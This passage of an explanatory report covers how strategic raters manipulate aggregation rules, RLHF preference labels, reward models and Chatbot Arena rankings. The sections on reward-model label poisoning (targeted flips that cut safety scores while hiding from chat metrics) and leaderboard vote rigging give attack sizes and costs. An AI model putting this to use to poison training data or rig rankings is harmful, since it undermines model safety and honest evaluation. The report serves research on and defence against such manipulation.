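| 4 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.05 |

The researchers also ran a simulation with 500,000 vectors in two dimensions and 5,000 strategic raters who shared a target. The gain from lying rose as the distribution became more stretched. They used a grid search to find the best lie, so they may have missed better ones.

### Why raters exaggerate where opinion is most polarised

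In the example with four groups, most of the disagreement is about the first criterion when X is large. If the result moves sideways, along the first criterion, the groups' pulls to the left and right still almost cancel. If it moves up, along the second, every group's pull tilts slightly downwards. The groups therefore resist a change on the second criterion X² times as strongly as a change on the first, so a strategic rater, whose pull is limited, can move the result further on the first.

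Suppose Λ is 4. A rater can then move the result by 4 hundredths of a point on the polarised criterion or by 1 hundredth on the other, or split their force between the two. This rater's target is 4.47 hundredths away on the polarised criterion and 0.89 hundredths away on the other.

| | Force on the first | Force on the second | Result, in hundredths | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
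| Honest | 0.89 | 0.45 | (3.58, 0.45) | 1.00 |
| Strategic | 0.97 | 0.26 | (3.87, 0.26) | 0.88 |

The strategic rater gives up some influence over the second criterion to gain more over the first. If many raters do this, their reports become even more stretched along the first criterion, which strengthens the incentive for everyone else to do the same. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this cycle could make raters ignore every criterion except the most polarised one. They infer this from the form of the most effective false report and haven't tested whether real raters behave this way.

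How much a rater can gain also depends on how much they care about each criterion. With Λ = 4, a rater who cares equally about both can gain by a factor of up to 1.25. The limit is 2.13 for a rater who cares twice as much about the polarised criterion, while one who cares twice as much about the other criterion can't gain at all.

### Stretching the space first

The skewed geometric median multiplies every vector by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median and then undoes the multiplication. In the simplest case, Σ stretches or shrinks each criterion. This is meant to give raters less influence on polarised criteria and more on the others, so that a rater who exaggerates on a divisive criterion gives up more influence elsewhere.

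For a rater who measures distance as ‖Sx‖, where S gives more weight to the criteria they care about, the large-crowd bound becomes SKEW(S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹). H_Σ is the crowd's resistance under the skewed rule. The incentive to lie disappears if H_Σ is proportional to S². The paper gives S^(1/2), but that contradicts both the formula and the paper's worked example.

Suppose half the raters are at (8, 0) and (−8, 0), and half at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The crowd resists changes on the first criterion eight times as strongly as on the second, and a rater who cares equally about both can gain by a factor of up to 1.59 from misreporting. If the site halves all first scores before taking the geometric median, then doubles the first score of the result, the resistance becomes equal on both criteria and the gain disappears.

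The method fails on the four groups at (±X, ±1). Stretching or shrinking a criterion changes everyone's pull, including the pulls that resist the strategic rater. Here the effects cancel exactly, so the ratio stays at X² however much the site rescales either criterion. A designer therefore can't assume that weakening the most divisive criterion will reduce the incentive to lie.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable Σ exists in general and how to compute it. Raters with different priorities would also need different matrices. And if the site estimates Σ from the ratings, raters may have a new reason to lie.

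### Items with few raters

The large-crowd bound gives little assurance for items with few raters. The proof's step for estimating H uses at least 8d²σ² / (δε²) raters, where d is the number of criteria, σ² is the largest variance of one rater's contribution to an entry of H, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ten criteria, δ = 0.05 and ε as large as σ, that is 16,000 raters. A smaller number may be enough in practice, but a typical Tournesol video has far fewer than 16,000. The raters also aren't an independent sample, because people choose what to rate and coalitions coordinate.

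An item with one rater gets that rater's vector under either median. With two raters, every point on the line segment between their vectors is a geometric median, so the site needs a tie-breaking rule. With three, a rater can already gain by a factor of 1.15 by lying.

Optional criteria are also a problem for the geometric median. A site could let raters pull only on the criteria they have scored, but this would reward skipping. A rater who disagrees equally with the current result on all ten criteria pulls with a force of 0.32 on each. By skipping nine, they can pull with their full force of 1 on the one that matters most to them. The coordinate-wise median avoids this because scoring one criterion doesn't reduce a rater's influence on the others.

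Adding QrMed's penalty, ‖z‖² / (2L), to the geometric median would stop a single rater from moving the whole vector by more than L, by the same argument as with one criterion, but it wouldn't make the rule strategyproof. For sparse ratings on separate, optional criteria, running QrMed on each criterion is safer because it limits each rater's effect on each score and keeps honesty optimal for raters with separable preferences. The geometric median makes more sense for budgets and other vectors whose parts have to fit together, if enough people vote.

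## Preference labels that train and rank language models

AI companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models more helpful and less harmful. Raters, often called labellers or annotators, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these choices so that it tends to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well. The reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, which helps when labels are sparse but also means that a dishonest label can change the scores of many other answers.

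### Pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(u(b) − u(a)))

where u is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Developers often pool everyone's labels without regard to who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores a reward model learns from pooled labels rank answers by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. Predicted wins rise with score, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn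 uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

The lie in Condorcet's Borda count example therefore also works on a reward model. Suppose the same 81 people compare every pair of answers, and the same nine supporters of A falsely put C above B. The table gives the fitted scores without the penalty, with C's score set to 0.

| | Wins, all honest | Score | Wins, nine lie | Score |
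|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1.29 | 101 | 1.06 |
| B | 109 | 1.44 | 100 | 1.04 |
| C | 33 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The lie puts A first. All nine labelled A honestly, so an audit of A's labels would find nothing wrong.

Pooling can also go wrong when everyone is honest, because a label doesn't record how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If these students make up 80% of users and each lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 units, mentioning it brings an average gain of 3.2 units. But 80% of labels oppose mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit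 from comparisons alone.

One proposal is to predict a range of scores for each answer, which reveals where raters disagree. In one experiment, a reward model that scored answers by the bottom 1% of the range gave the harmful answer the higher score on 13% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving), compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. This method favours consensus even more strongly than Tournesol's 20th percentile does, so it would probably also help a few hostile raters lower a good answer's score.

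### One rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who lie to get a language model they like better. They assume that a rater's reward from an answer is linear:

reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

The φs are known features of the answer, such as its length or formality, and the θs are weights that measure how much the rater values each feature. Each of k raters labels n pairs of answers, and dishonest raters label them using weights other than their own. The designer wants the policy (the model's way of choosing answers) with the highest average reward across raters.

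Some methods estimate each rater's weights separately, add them up and choose the best policy for the total. Suppose one rater cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2. Answer a has half a unit of each feature, while answer b has three-quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. With honest labels, answer a totals 1 and answer b totals 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as they like feature 1, the total for answer a drops to 0.5. The model now gives answer b, and the first rater's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

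A second example shows how much damage a lie can do. Here is a simplified version with eleven raters.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer b | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Weights of ten honest raters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the eleventh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights the eleventh pretends to have | 0 | 0 | 11 |

None of the raters care about feature 3. If they all report honestly, answer a has a total reward of 10 and answer b has 0.01. The eleventh rater's lie raises b's apparent total to 11, so the model gives b. The raters' true total reward falls from 10 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01.

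Raters never state their weights, so the eleventh rater has to fake a weight of 11 through their labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices indicate a stronger preference. A rater with a weight of 1 on a feature chooses an answer with one more unit of it 73% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 11 chooses it almost always. Someone who mechanically picks whichever answer has more of feature 3 therefore seems to care about it much more than honest raters whose choices vary.

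A designer could block this particular lie by rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall length, since b's apparent total would then be at most about 1. But rescaling doesn't prevent manipulation in general. In the example with two raters, the lie still works after rescaling, because b beats a by 0.53 to 0.5.

### Why a strategyproof method can be k times worse

Making the method strategyproof can reduce the total reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters will, for some preferences, achieve at most about 1/k of the best possible total reward.

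The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes an answer to a single prompt, and each answer has its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one particular rater or never produce more than two of the answers.

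Suppose ten raters each score answers from 0 to 1. If the method always follows the first rater, who likes X best and Y second, while the other nine like Y best and X least, it chooses X for a total score of about 1, when Y would have given almost 10. If the method can only produce two answers and all ten raters rank both near the bottom, the total is close to zero.

For methods that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a later theorem by Gibbard. That theorem is about rankings, and labels can also reveal how strongly people feel, but a shorter argument covers that case. Suppose ten raters each value a different answer and get nothing from the others. At least one of the ten answers has a chance of one in ten or lower. Under a strategyproof method, the rater who wants that answer can't raise its chance by pretending to care more or less than they do, so the chance stays that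 low however much they care. If they value their answer at 1,000 and the other raters value theirs at 1 each, the best policy always gives the first rater's answer, for a total value of 1,000, while the method averages at most about 101.

These worst cases require raters who disagree completely or differ enormously in how much they care. They are also why the next method needs an assumption about which policies are possible.

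### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values a policy can achieve form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. A policy can then set each feature's average anywhere in its range, independently of the others. If each range runs from −1 to 1, the best policy for a given set of weights sets every feature with a positive weight to 1 and every feature with a negative weight to −1.

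Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a rater's labels would have been most probable.)

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's labels alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labels.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median of the raters' weights for every combination of points in these regions. The result is a set of possible medians.
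4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If the designer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this would be a majority vote on the direction of each feature, and honesty would be every rater's best strategy. Suppose three raters give humour weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −5. The median is positive (0.1), so the model is as humorous as possible, and the third rater gains nothing by claiming −50.

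With limited data, labelling honestly is only approximately the best strategy. A rater who slightly likes humour may, by chance, give labels that suggest they are neutral about it or even dislike it. By answering as if they loved humour, they make sure the algorithm infers that they like it.

The first error bound limits how much a rater can gain from lying. Leaving out logarithmic terms, it is

gain ≤ C × κᵢ × √(d / n)

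where C is a constant and κᵢ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the features. It has to allow for every possible policy, because a lie could lead the model to any of them. The second bound limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

loss ≤ C × √(d / k) + C × κ* × k × √(d / n)

κ* measures coverage only for the best policy, using the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. The bound's first term comes from using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimating the weights. The same bound holds if raters use a manipulative strategy that is best for them whatever the others do.

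#### What sparse labels do to the guarantee

The second term grows with the number of raters unless each rater also supplies many more labels. The table assumes ten features and ignores the constants and κ*.

| Raters | First term | Labels per rater to bring the second term down to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 billion |

The factor of k is probably larger than necessary, since a median never moves farther than the input that moves most. Without that factor, 1,000 labels per rater would be enough in every row, but that is still a lot to ask of a volunteer.

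Coverage is a harder problem. With ten features, each rater has to compare at least ten pairs that differ in independent ways. If a rater never sees two answers that differ in humour, their labels give no information about humour, and κᵢ is infinite. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding a small number λ to the measure of coverage in every direction. This makes κᵢ finite but still at least 1/√λ, while the allowance for estimation error is at least B√λ, where B is the maximum length of a rater's weight vector. The product of the two is at least B for any λ, and no rater can get more reward than B from a single feature, so the bound guarantees nothing for such a rater.

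Coverage depends on which pairs a rater sees, and raters can't change it through their labels. A company that hires raters can choose pairs that cover every feature. A company that has chatbot users compare answers to their own prompts has much less control over the pairs.

#### Where the assumptions fail

The box assumption is unrealistic for many features. For example, a model can't make an answer both as short and as detailed as possible. When features conflict, a separate majority vote on each one can select a combination that the model can't produce, and the proof that honesty is best no longer applies.

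The first term of the loss bound also needs a condition that the paper doesn't state. According to its proof, the median of the raters' weights approaches the mean as more raters join. That is true when opinions are spread symmetrically but can fail when they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the mean weight on mentioning the grant is 3.2 and the median is −1, however many students take part, so the pessimistic median would leave the grant out, as the Borda count does.

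### Payments, weights and tolerance for bad labels

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without restricting what raters want. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several payment schemes, including one by Sun and colleagues, and note that such schemes often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Suppose three raters value a formal style over a casual one by 3, −1 and −1. The formal style wins, and the first rater pays 2, the combined loss to the other two. If the first rater valued formality at only 1, they could still win by claiming 3, but they would pay 2 for something worth 1 to them.

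Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings. Payments of this kind also fail against coalitions. Suppose two raters value formality at 1 each and three others value it at −1 each. If the first two each claim 10, formality wins and would still win without either one's claim, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts could do the same.

Hao and Duan instead change raters' weights over time. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method takes a weighted average of the labels and gradually identifies the most accurate rater, adjusting the weights to encourage honesty. It assumes that raters want to influence the estimated rewards, although a real manipulator cares about what the final model does. It also needs a standard of accuracy, which is easier to find when raters judge facts than when they judge matters of taste.

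Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive each user is. They show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If μ is the share of people who prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

If μ is 0.6, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, and a careless user does so 50% of the time. Telling these two users apart takes roughly 100 labels from each, but most users of a sparse platform give far fewer. The developer also has to estimate μ separately, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or barely attentive with μ at 1. The method is meant to remove careless labels. Like the sensitivity weights for Community Notes, it would do little against someone who lies only rarely.

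Other researchers assume nothing about raters' motives and design training methods that tolerate a fixed fraction of bad labels. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues allow an attacker to alter both the labels and the features of what raters compared, while Bukharin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues consider only flipped labels. These methods are a better defense against malicious raters than a strategyproof rule is. But the tolerated fraction is of labels, not raters, so if 1% of raters are malicious and each supplies ten times as many labels as an honest rater, the method has to tolerate about 9% bad labels.

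### Following a random rater

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule called random dictatorship, in which the model picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. If the designer sets each rater's chance of being picked beforehand, raters can't gain by lying, because their preferences matter only when they are picked. If all raters prefer the same answer, the model gives it.

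Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under the linear assumption, a single model can match the rule's average effect on every rater, exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate model for each rater. For instance, if 70% of raters prefer one of two answers, the single model could give that answer 70% of the time.

The rule's worst-case loss is provably unlimited, because the rule ignores how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, the model would mention the grant one time in five.

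| Rule | How often the chatbot mentions the grant | Average benefit per student |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | always | 3.2 |
| Highest score from pooled labels | never | 0 |
| Pessimistic median | never | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 20% of the time | 0.64 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers. In all four datasets, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because extreme cases like the one in their proof didn't arise. But in the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people, it left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random, as did ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. The tests took each person's estimated preferences as given, so they didn't measure how well the rule performs when most people have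 supplied only a few labels.

The paper also shows that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is strategyproof if raters label without error and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. This is compatible with the Borda result because the two assume different ways of using the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that follow the scores, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that training optimizes for the answer with the highest score. In the second case, a small change in the labels can change which answer comes first, so raters have a reason to lie.

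Random dictatorship is a poor choice where a single bad answer does serious harm. If 1% of raters want the model to help with dangerous requests, it will help about 1% of the time, whereas under a majority vote it would never help.

### How few bad labels are enough

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how flipping labels affects reward models trained on about 102,000 pairs of answers, many of them about safety. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, chosen either at random or to make the model worse at judging safety. The table gives scores out of 100 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a model with about one billion parameters.

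| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

About 510 targeted label flips lowered the safety score by nine points, while ten times as many random flips barely changed it. For a model three times as large, the score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with 0.5% targeted flips and to 75.1 with 5%. The targeted flips barely lowered the chat score, so a developer who checked only general answer quality could miss the damage.

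The attacker in this experiment could choose among all the labels in the dataset. A hired rater sees only a small part of it and would find it hard to do as much harm, so the experiment is a better guide to what someone inside the company or its data supplier could do. It tested only the reward models, and the effect on a language model tuned to them could be larger or smaller.

Shi and colleagues tried removing suspicious pairs from the original data, which nobody had tampered with. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2.

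### Public leaderboards

People also use preference labels to rank finished models. On Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores and publishes the ranking. AI companies care about their position, so they have a motive to manipulate it.

These rankings share the weaknesses of the Borda count. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that strategic voting, strategic nomination (choosing which models to enter) and strategic prompting could each substantially change models' rankings in tests on LMArena data. The table with answers A, B and C shows how nomination can work. A beats B by 41 votes to 40 when they are the only two answers. Adding C puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing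 Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that removing influential models can also reorder many of the others.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank on the leaderboard. The researchers used an offline copy of Chatbot Arena with about 1.7 million past votes and assumed that the attacker could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time.

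| Move | Dishonest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Third to fourth | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Fourth to fifth | 163 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the eight one-place moves among the top five took more. Models with few votes were easier to move, as items with few ratings usually are. The attacker needs about 65 prompts for each vote because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears.

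*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found a more efficient strategy that improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. It also tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones are needed.

Careless votes can also distort a ranking. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that models can move by up to five places if 10% of votes are poor, whether from apathetic or hostile visitors.

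#### Defences

Without defences, the attack in the table would cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on voting speed, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA in January 2025. Its operators said then that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

If voters must log in and each account can submit only 100 prompts, moving a model from second to first takes 450 accounts. Ignoring votes on prompts that someone has used before would add about $2.20 per prompt, the researchers estimate, or $99,000 for the same move. This would work less well against a model's own developer, who has other ways to recognise its answers. Requiring logins may also change who votes and what they ask, because people behave differently when they aren't anonymous.

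The site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from the usual pattern. The researchers' test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking exposes this second group, but makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. By design, the test also wrongly flags about one in a hundred honest users, and those with unusual tastes are the most likely to be flagged.

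Leading models are often nearly tied, which is part of the problem. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings based on MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were noticeably more robust. If a leaderboard reported such close models as tied, a manipulator would gain less from a few votes, but readers would also lose some of the clear ranking they want.

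## Testing resistance when there is no true score

Suppose 30 people rate an item +1 and another 30 rate it −1. The first group may be honest and the second colluding to lower a good item's score, or the second may be honest and the first colluding to raise a bad item's score. The ratings are identical in both cases, so a rule that treats raters alike must give the same score. If the right score is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, any score is off by at least 1 in one of them. QrMed returns 0, which is off by 1 in both.

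Ratings of other items don't settle which block of raters is honest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that when fewer than half of raters are reliable, dishonest raters can copy the reliable ones' whole pattern of ratings with the items shuffled. Both blocks then look equally coherent, and only information from outside the ratings can tell them apart. A third possibility is that all 60 raters are honest and simply disagree. If so, and the ratings express taste, there is no true score.

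Designers often break the tie by assuming that most raters mean well. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies this assumption in a vote between two options when nobody can observe the relevant facts directly. It shows that the vote can still reach the outcome a fully informed majority would choose, as long as no coalition exceeds a certain share of voters. That share stays above zero even when the majority is barely over half. But on a sparse platform, an honest majority of all raters doesn't guarantee an honest majority on each item.

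### Auditing a few items

A site's operators can break a tie between two blocks of raters by rating some items themselves. If the blocks disagree about every item and the operators judge each item correctly 80% of the time, they can identify the honest block with 98% probability by rating nine items.

Steinhardt and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for finding the top share β of a site's items when a share α of raters is reliable. The other raters may lie, collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

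1. The site assigns about k random items to each rater.
2. For each rater, the algorithm estimates which items would be in their top β if they had rated everything. Two raters seldom share an item, so it fills in the whole table at once, favouring solutions in which a few patterns explain most rows. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their rows should come out alike.
3. The operators rate about k₀ random items, and the algorithm keeps the share α of rows that fit the operators' ratings best.
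4. It averages those rows and uses the result to pick the items.

There can be at most 1/α separate blocks as large as the reliable one, so the operators only need enough ratings to choose among a few blocks. With at least 99% probability, the chosen items' average quality is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, if

k ≥ C / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ C × log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

where C stands for a constant that may differ between the two conditions. The table sets both constants to 1 and β to 0.2, and assumes as many items as raters.

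| Reliable share α | Permitted loss ε | Ratings from each rater | Ratings from the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 25,000 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 400,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 390,000 | 600 |

Neither the operators' work nor the raters' work grows with the site. The operators' work is manageable, but 25,000 ratings each is far too many for volunteers who make about 19 comparisons. (The conference abstract by Steinhardt and colleagues has α where the theorem has α³, which makes the burden look smaller.) The researchers expect that a better analysis or algorithm could reduce the raters' work. They tentatively hope for a formula that would need only about 87 ratings in the first row, again ignoring constants.

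*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives a related algorithm for estimating an average when only a minority fraction α of the data is good. It returns about 1/α candidate answers, and roughly log(1/α) vetted data points are enough to choose between them. For the item with 60 ratings, the candidates would be +1 and −1.

Audits protect a site's overall quality better than they protect any particular item. If the algorithm picks 200 items with ε = 0.1, the guarantee allows 20 worthless items to replace 20 perfect ones. Random audits also tend to miss narrow attacks. If colluders lie about only five of 1,000 items, auditing 50 at random misses all five 77% of the time. The operators should rate after everyone else, as Steinhardt and colleagues do, so colluders can't adapt to the audit.

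The theorem defines reliable raters as those who rank items roughly as the operators do. This definition makes sense for checking whether a caption matches a picture, but for political videos it would select the block of raters who share the operators' politics. That is also the main objection to trusted seeds.

### Assigning raters at random

Random assignment stops colluders from gathering on one item, so their share of an item's raters depends on chance and on their share of the whole crowd. If 20% of accounts are malicious, the chance that they form a majority on an item is as follows.

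| Raters per item | Chance of a malicious majority | Expected number among 35,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 2,030 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 690 |
| 25 | 0.04% | 13 |

With five raters per item, colluders would control about 2,000 items, but they couldn't choose which ones. This is a large improvement for a politician or company that fears a targeted attack.

The calculation assumes that people rate what the site assigns them. If honest volunteers skip dull items and malicious accounts never do, the malicious share of ratings on those items rises. Random assignment also doesn't protect against a site-wide malicious majority, and it can't show which block is honest when the two are equally large.

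### Looking for raters who move together

Colluders often rate the same items the same way, but so do honest people with similar views. Suppose members of a political camp each approve of 95% of the notes that favour their side, independently of one another. Two members agree about such a note 90.5% of the time, and they agree about 20 in a row 14% of the time. A test that treated ratings as coin flips would give 20 agreements in a row a probability of about one in a million. If 1,000 members all rated the same 20 notes, about 68,000 pairs would match perfectly without any collusion.

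Even if a test for collusion is accurate, most of the raters it flags can be honest, because colluders are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 raters collude, and a test flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 450 colluders and 995 honest raters, so 69% of the flagged raters are honest.

Sparse ratings make collusion harder to detect, because most pairs of raters have too few items in common to compare. Colluders who know the test can also disagree on some items they don't care about to avoid detection. Evidence about behaviour is more convincing than agreement alone. Honest people with the same opinion rarely open accounts within the same minute or post identical text, as some accounts in the UK election case did.

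### Paying for informative answers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each rater according to how well their report predicts other people's reports. It relies on a rater's experience changing what they should expect others to report. Someone who had a good meal at a restaurant should expect more good reviews than someone who had a bad meal there.

Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, work through an example with 100 raters, two-thirds of whom have a high opinion of an item on average. A rater with a high opinion expects 80% of the others to share it. One with a low opinion expects 60% of the others to have a low opinion too. The site compares each rater with all the others and pays the average of these amounts:

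| | Other rater reports high | Other rater reports low |
|---|---|---|
| Report high | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Report low | 0.28 | 0.68 |

If everyone else is honest, a rater with a low opinion can expect a reward of 0.52 for reporting it and 0.20 for claiming a high one. A rater with a high opinion can expect 0.68 for honesty and 0.36 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The average reward when everyone is honest is 0.627.

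But if all 100 raters agree beforehand to report high, each gets 0.92, and the site learns nothing. Agreeing to report low also beats honesty, at 0.68. A smaller coalition can profit too. Han, Tao and colleagues prove that with n raters, a coalition of k members gains on average by always reporting high if

k > (4/15) × (n − 1) + 1

With 100 raters, the smallest coalition that gains from colluding has 28 members. (The paper says 27, but at that size honest rating still scores slightly higher.) If members insist on never losing, whatever opinion they turn out to have, the coalition needs 45. A different scoring formula raises the minimum only from 28 to 29. On an item with ten raters, four colluders are enough.

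Some payment rules deter such coalitions. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes payments that leave colluders earning less than honest raters, provided that everyone outside the coalition is honest. The simplest version also assumes that colluders all follow the same strategy and don't pay one another. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that, under one rule for rewarding people who submit machine-learning models, honesty remains optimal when just under half the participants are malicious, if the honest models are as accurate as possible. If the best possible model has a 10% error rate on each of two classes and the honest models have 30%, the limit drops from a half to a third.

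All these payments work only if raters want the money. In the restaurant example, lying about a bad meal costs 0.32, and an owner who gains more than that from a good review will lie anyway. Peer prediction therefore suits lazy raters better than raters with a stake in the result.

#### Experiments with real payments

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people choose the honest equilibrium. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game about Halloween sweets. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid players according to how their claims compared with those of other players. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk to one another.

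One such payment rule paid an average of 0.91 for honesty and 1.20 or 1.50 for always claiming the same sweet. Under rules like this, most players settled on claims that revealed nothing. Other rules made such coordination unprofitable or unstable, and players mostly avoided it, but they still didn't become honest. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) gives two reasons for caution. Reporting the sweet took almost no effort, so the experiment didn't test whether payments encourage careful work. The players also saw only the payoffs, whereas a real survey could explain that honesty is a good strategy if others are honest. Still, the results suggest that a site could make honest volunteers less honest by paying them this way.

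#### Agreeing on something irrelevant

Raters can coordinate without planning to. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's argument takes work, but its length is obvious. If everyone grades by length, they agree perfectly and collect the full reward. Gao et al. prove that a payment rule based only on the raters' reports can't guarantee that honest grading earns at least as much as every other equilibrium, unless the designer knows in advance how honest opinions are distributed.

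They recommend spot checks instead. The site occasionally gets a trusted grade for an essay and pays the student for matching it, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. Suppose a match earns $10, careful grading matches 80% of the time, grading by length matches 50% of the time, and the student values the extra effort of grading carefully at 25 cents. Checking one essay in ten is then enough to make careful grading worthwhile.

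Adding peer prediction makes this harder. If the site pays students $10 for matching another student whenever it doesn't check an essay, careful students earn that payment only 68% of the time, while students who all grade by length always earn it. The site now has to check 56% of essays before careful grading pays better than everyone grading by length. Gao and colleagues prove that spot checks alone need fewer trusted grades than a broad class of schemes that combine them with peer prediction. But where opinions legitimately differ, spot checks reward students for guessing the trusted grader's taste.

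#### Asking raters to predict the crowd

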